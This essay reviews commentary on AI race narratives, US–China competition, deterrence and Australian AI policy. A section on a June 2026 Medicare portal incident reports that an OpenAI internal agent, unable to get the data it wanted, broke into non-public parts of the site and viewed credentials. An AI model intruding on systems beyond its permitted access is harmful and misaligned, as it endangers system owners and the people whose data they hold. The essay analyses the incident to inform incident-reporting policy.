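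Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* offers a different objection to the idea of a single AI race. Chan develops this objection in testimony, arguing that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI than about making models efficient, spreading their use and putting AI into machines. The Chinese company Unitree, for instance, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

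Chan attributes Chinese companies' focus on efficiency partly to a shortage of chips and capital, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building human-level AI. With more chips, they might compete more directly with the American companies.

The language of racing has also influenced policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2021 report from a US commission chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and filled with industry insiders. The commission warned about China's progress and called for more federal money for AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls the following year. Suspicion is reasonable when an industry recommends more spending on its own products, but the warning could still have been correct.

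### Why deterrence might not stop a race

In *The Nuclear Fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute on 28 January 2026, David Tan assumes much of what Roggeveen leaves open. He considers a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Tan disagrees with the many policymakers who expect something like the Cold War, in which fear of retaliation kept both sides cautious.

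In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence worked because enough of each side's submarines and hardened silos would survive a first strike to hit back. AGI could remove that protection, because whoever had it first might break into the rival's networks and disable its forces before it could respond. Each side would then have a reason to deploy an unfinished and unsafe system to avoid coming second. Tan calls this situation the "suicide region" and argues that states would race even if the probability of catastrophe were high.

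A simple example shows what this conclusion depends on. Suppose a state assigns a value of 100 to winning, 50 to a standoff in which nobody deploys AGI, 0 to losing and −100 to a catastrophe for everyone. If anyone races, the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win. The state's average results are then as follows.

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
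|---|---|---|
| State races | −25 | 0 |
| State holds back | −50 | 50 |

With these numbers, a state does better by racing if its rival races and by holding back if its rival holds back, so the two sides race only if they expect each other to. If the chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent, racing would be better whatever the rival did. Tan's argument is therefore strongest when the danger is fairly small or governments underestimate it. When both sides accept that the danger is large, a reliable way to check on each other could be enough to stop them from racing. Tan calls for restructuring the game instead of relying on trust, but does not explain how.

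There is also a dispute about whether AI would defeat nuclear deterrence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani treat this question as determining the stakes of the whole competition. If nuclear deterrence survives, even a country with much better AI could not impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival. Tan's scenario requires the winner to disable almost all of its rival's missiles and submarines, and to be confident that it has, because even a few surviving weapons would make the attack extremely risky.

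Others would try to deter a rival before its project succeeds. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a plan for the United States to threaten retaliation against any destabilising AI project, particularly one aimed at superintelligence. This avoids Tan's objection, since the threat comes while the rival can still be hurt. But the plan requires good intelligence about how close a project is to success, and a mistake could start the conflict the plan was meant to prevent.

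### Attitudes and narratives

In *The real AI gap between China and the West*, published by the Lowy Institute on 4 March 2026, William Topping argues that the difference between the two lies in the stories they tell about AI. China's national AI plan presents the technology as part of the country's "great rejuvenation", Topping writes, while Western policies such as the White House's non-binding AI Bill of Rights of 2022 and the European Union's AI Act start from its risks.

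Topping argues that a national mission gives institutions a clear signal to adopt AI, while a focus on risk leaves them waiting for permission. In Australia, several regulators share responsibility for data, so a hospital or school may have to choose between competing priorities. Topping's evidence includes conversations with 25 Australian, Chinese and American professionals. Clinicians and educators described colleagues using AI informally without knowing whether their institutions allowed it.

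That is a plausible account of a real problem, but 25 conversations cannot show that narratives caused it. Unclear rules could slow adoption under any national story. The contrast is also too simple, since China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, and talk in Washington of a race is itself a story about mobilising a country.

*The AI "enthusiasm" gap is a dangerous misnomer*, published by the Lowy Institute on 27 October 2026, is much warier of copying China. It responds to a KPMG survey in which 69 per cent of people in China, but only 35 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Some commentators treat this difference as a strategic advantage for China. The article argues that the comparison ignores how the Chinese state promotes AI and has silenced or arrested critics of digital technology, and that calling the difference a "gap"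 implies Americans should close it by arguing less.

Censorship is a good reason to be careful with the 69 per cent figure, because people may hide their doubts or never hear the case against AI, but we can't infer from censorship alone how much lower the true figure would be. Public approval could still be useful to Beijing, since people who accept AI for bad reasons may adopt it quickly anyway.

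The author argues more convincingly that enthusiasm in China does not explain why Chinese models have spread abroad. Developers elsewhere use them because they are cheap and free to download. An American company could compete for those developers by releasing a good open model, without first having to persuade sceptical voters.

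## What its contributors advise for Australia and the Indo-Pacific

Australia develops no frontier models, so its government has to decide how to use and control systems that foreign companies build. Contributors to The Interpreter advise the government to specialise in a few parts of the industry and to get better at handling incidents. One article also argues for regional rules.

### Capability advantage

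In the Lowy Institute's *Australia doesn't need to win the AI race*, Vikas Kumar argues that each country should look for the parts of the AI stack where it can be world-class. Kumar, whom the institute lists as a professor of international business at the University of Sydney, thinks value is spreading from the models to energy, chips and data centres, and to business applications and the private data behind them. Taiwan has its chip factories, and Singapore has invested in governance and skills. Australia has critical minerals, respected universities, renewable energy potential and trusted relationships across the region, and Kumar wants the government to connect these strengths.

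The Lowy Institute published a sequel, *Australia’s AI edge is staying ready, not leading the race*, on 8 October 2026. In it, Kumar adds that a strength can go out of date, and defines *capability advantage* as being better placed after one technological change to undertake the next. Each change leaves behind infrastructure and know-how, but also dependencies and rigid habits. For example, a data centre built for this year's chips is a lasting advantage only if its power and cooling can handle the next generation.

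The first article recommends that Australia concentrate on selected areas, while the second says Australia cannot know whether the next bottleneck will be compute, electricity, skills or something else. The two are compatible if Australia specialises in what it sells and keeps a broader competence inside government.

Kumar would judge a policy by whether it improves officials' technical expertise, strengthens their ties with universities and companies, makes new systems easier to evaluate, leaves room for future computing needs, and builds public trust. Trust is hard to build in a country where most people think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. These criteria are sensible, but they have no threshold for success, and almost any training course would improve expertise a little. A firmer test would be whether the government gets faster at evaluating new models or confirming break-ins. It would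 be a failure if Australia ended up with expensive infrastructure that it could not upgrade without a foreign supplier's consent.

The National AI Plan of December 2025 aims to capture the opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI and set up an Office of AI in his department. Kumar welcomes the office because it can coordinate policy across government, but warns that it could become just another institutional layer.

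The mandatory standards were a change of direction. As late as April, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) still described established laws as the foundation for managing AI's risks. Kumar worries that rigid rules written for one generation of technology will suit the next badly. In a Lowy Institute article on the old laws, Ian Gribble expected the earliest trouble in workplaces, where software sets rosters and monitors staff. He thought delay there would damage trust faster than any abstract debate about frontier AI, but the government's first big test came from a frontier developer.

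### Managed dependence

Kumar sees access to frontier models as only one of several possible bottlenecks, but Merchant (2026) starts with it in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. Merchant argues that Australia cannot become self-sufficient in AI. By one estimate, developing frontier AI costs about US$500 billion, more than a hundred times the spending in the most detailed Australian proposal. Australian-owned data centres would still need American-designed chips.

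Merchant instead proposes *managed dependence*, which means accepting reliance on the United States and negotiating its terms. Australia would seek access to models as capable as those available in the United States, and reliable computing power on Australian soil for sensitive work. It would pursue these through an agreement with Washington, deals with the AI companies, and conditions on American firms that want to build data centres in Australia.

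Australia could lose access to American technology it relies on. In June 2026 a US directive suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone, including Americans. Australia has committed its top-secret government cloud to one American provider, Amazon Web Services, and has no alternative in place at that classification level.

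Merchant tests each asset Australia might bargain with by asking whether the American AI industry needs it, could design around it, or could get it elsewhere. This is a much stricter version of Kumar's advice to become indispensable, and few assets pass. American cloud companies have disclosed investments of about US$16.5 billion in Australia, less than in Japan (US$18.1 billion) or India (US$36.2 billion). Among critical minerals, only neodymium and praseodymium, rare earths used in magnets, give Australia a strong enough position, though gallium could join them if Australia expands its refining. Merchant sees a bigger opportunity in hosting the data centres that train American models, since Australia has land, energy and Washington's trust.

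Merchant rules out threatening to withhold any of this, because a close ally's bargaining power comes from trust. That is the weakest part of the plan, since the June directive made no exception for allies. A written exemption would help, but Merchant notes that Britain's technology deal allows Washington to suspend it over unrelated trade issues. Kumar prefers to have partnerships with Japan, India, Singapore and Europe as well, which would spread the risk, although none of them can currently supply a frontier model.

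The government's security advice puts less emphasis on access to frontier AI. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* warns that frontier AI makes old systems and poor security habits more dangerous, but says agencies "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Merchant thinks only a frontier model will be enough to patch vulnerabilities once others have such models. Starting with the basics is cheaper, but it helps less against a flaw that nobody has found yet.

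Merchant would also limit the Australian AI Safety Institute, a government body, to evaluating national security risks with Australia's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, because many other institutions can do general safety testing but few can work with classified information. The institute receives A$7.5 million a year, about one-eighteenth of its British counterpart's budget, so it has to choose its work carefully. But an institute focused on what adversaries can do might never have tested for the behaviour in the Medicare case, where the agent was looking for statistics on skin medicines.

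### The Medicare portal incident

Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. In June 2026 OpenAI gave a research task on medical spending to an internal AI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When the agent could not get the data it was looking for, it broke into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics website. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

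| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
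| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese discloses the intrusion in New York and the government begins a review | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI testifies to a parliamentary committee | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts the review's 18 recommendations | 144 |

These are Australian dates. Albanese said the intrusion happened on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), and it was still the 18th in the United States.

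The known harm was small. The portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that handle claims and payments, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The Lowy Institute's *The AI alarm is loud. The incident response is too quiet*, published on 12 October, still treats the slow notification as a serious weakness in its own right. It says someone opened OpenAI's email five days after it arrived, but the tabled documents show that staff saw it the next day and took until the fifth day to confirm the flaw.

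Most of the delay happened at OpenAI. Of the 92 days before the prime minister's office heard about the intrusion, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded it and another 29 before the company told anyone in Australia. The Australian government took the last nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office, which is slow for a break-in but a small part of the total.

The first notice also seems to have been incomplete. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but according to the Interpreter article's account of the October hearing, the agent had viewed some. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, told the committee that the company should have notified the authorities immediately, before it knew every detail. That seems right, as long as companies must also correct their early reports.

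OpenAI had already apologised and promised an Australian task force, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported on 29 September. The government told departments to urgently review the security of their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

### What the government has decided

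The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet issued the *Terms of Reference* on 24 September for a review of whether Australia's laws and information-sharing arrangements could cope with an AI-driven cyber incident. The department led the review with other agencies, including Services Australia, whose own response was among the matters under review.

The published recommendations are more cautious than the announcement that came with them. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes several of them, including one that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". In the announcement, Albanese promised to make AI companies report cyber incidents and *misaligned* behaviour, which goes against what a system's developers or users intended. A new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties.

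The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) says the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that companies have no new duty to report for now and that there is no start date. The industry may not strongly oppose mandatory reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so.

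The duty's effect depends on when it begins. If it begins when a company discovers an incident, it would have covered the 29 days that OpenAI waited but not the 54 days before that. It could also give companies a reason to look less carefully for incidents. A requirement to monitor agents during testing would matter at least as much, and the government is considering requiring security controls at every stage of development. Another recommendation, to explore legal protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, might also make companies more willing to look for them.

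The review also suggested making it a criminal offence for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model they developed from doing harm. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the June intrusion would have broken the proposed laws. Parliament should ask the same question when it considers the bill, because a law prompted by this incident ought to cover it.

The full report remains unpublished, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said it showed that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Outsiders cannot check that claim, and the urgent order to review outdated systems casts some doubt on it. Tony Burke's *CYBER INCIDENT REVIEW BOARD ESTABLISHED* describes a board that Australia already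 has to conduct no-fault reviews of significant cyber incidents. A review by that board would be more convincing than the agencies' assessment of themselves.

The plan also gives the AI Safety Institute the job of independently assessing AI models, a broader role than Merchant recommends. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified people would come from, a practical version of Kumar's question about technical expertise. The safety institute's present budget is not reassuring on this point.

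### Whether to slow down as well

The Interpreter article on the incident argues that slowing AI development is unrealistic but that building the capacity to detect and report misbehaviour is achievable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for pacing frontier development because capabilities were advancing faster than the industry's ability to control them. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, but the article says China sees a slowdown as an attempt to preserve American dominance, Donald Trump fears losing ground to China, and neither seems likely to give way first.

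This is a good reason to doubt that a slowdown will happen soon, but one may still be needed. If Amodei is right about control, faster reporting would let governments learn of failures sooner but might not make those failures rarer. Reporting also helps most when there is time to respond. The Medicare intrusion apparently did little damage in the 83 days before OpenAI told Australia about it, but a worse one might do its damage within hours.

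Other critics want binding limits whether or not development slows. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that AI companies are too rich for fines to work and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. Even the White House, which rejects a slowdown, has backed voluntary commitments by leading companies to stronger internal controls and independent evaluation.

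A government can support both incident reporting and an agreed slowdown in AI development. Incident reports would help governments judge whether a slowdown was necessary, and any slowdown would need a way to catch developers who broke it. For Australia, the main difference is that it can, on its own, require reports from companies that want to do business there, but it cannot pause a training run in California. It makes sense to legislate for reporting first and argue for wider limits through diplomacy.

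### Rules made in the region

The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, published on 3 September 2026, argues that regional blocs such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Pacific Islands Forum can make AI rules while rivalry between the United States and China holds up global ones. These groups already exist, so they can move faster than a new coalition, and they can concentrate on local problems such as election deepfakes. The article proposes making the rules binding by tying them to trade agreements.

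ASEAN's record gives this only limited support. Its 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics and its expanded 2025 guide on generative AI are both voluntary. The article presents the Digital Economy Framework Agreement as more promising, a treaty-level deal that it says will include provisions on AI governance. But a binding treaty can still commit its members only to cooperate on AI. The digital agreement between Singapore and Australia, which the article uses as a template, has binding provisions on data flows but only formal cooperation on AI.

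The other examples are not much stronger. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each banned the chatbot Grok over deepfakes, but they acted separately, which suggests that national law was quicker. The article also cites the European Union's AI Act as proof that a smaller group can legislate. But the EU has a court and a commission that can enforce its laws against member states, while ASEAN has no equivalent and makes decisions by consensus.

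A trade agreement might provide some of the missing enforcement. The article suggests the CPTPP, a trade pact that includes Australia, Japan and several Southeast Asian countries. Neither the United States nor China is a member, so member governments would still have to apply the pact's rules to foreign AI companies themselves. A company would find a dozen markets harder to ignore than Australia alone. But members would have to be willing to restrict trade with a partner that broke the rules, and few governments would want to do that in a dispute about a chatbot.

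The article concludes that some binding governance is better than none, but Kumar's warning about rigid rules applies here. Detailed technical standards could be out of date before a dozen countries had ratified them. A shared duty to report incidents would stay relevant for longer, and it would be useful because an agent that breaks into one country's website could do the same in a neighbouring country.

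### AI-made propaganda from abroad

In September 2026 Australian researchers uncovered a foreign network of hundreds of Facebook pages that used AI deepfakes to impersonate Australian politicians. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile influence peddling, slopaganda style*, published on 22 September, discusses the network as part of a wider problem. "AI slop" is cheap, mass-produced content designed to attract attention, and "slopaganda" is slop used as propaganda. The article warns that hostile actors can use the same tools and platforms as commercial slop producers and hide among them.

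The Australian case shows how hard it is to tell commercial and political motives apart. The researchers linked the network to an influencer business in Sri Lanka, and Facebook was paying for content on about 10 per cent of the network's pages. That suggests a commercial motive, and the article doesn't link the network to any government. The evidence of a political purpose is stronger for Singapore, where AI-generated presenters on TikTok portrayed the country as economically reliant on China. But the signs of coordination there include posting many videos in a short time, which a business seeking advertising revenue would also do.

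Facebook can discourage a commercial producer by cutting off payments, but a state that wants to influence voters doesn't need the money. Removing pages that impersonate politicians would work against both, and Facebook could do it without first finding out who is behind them.
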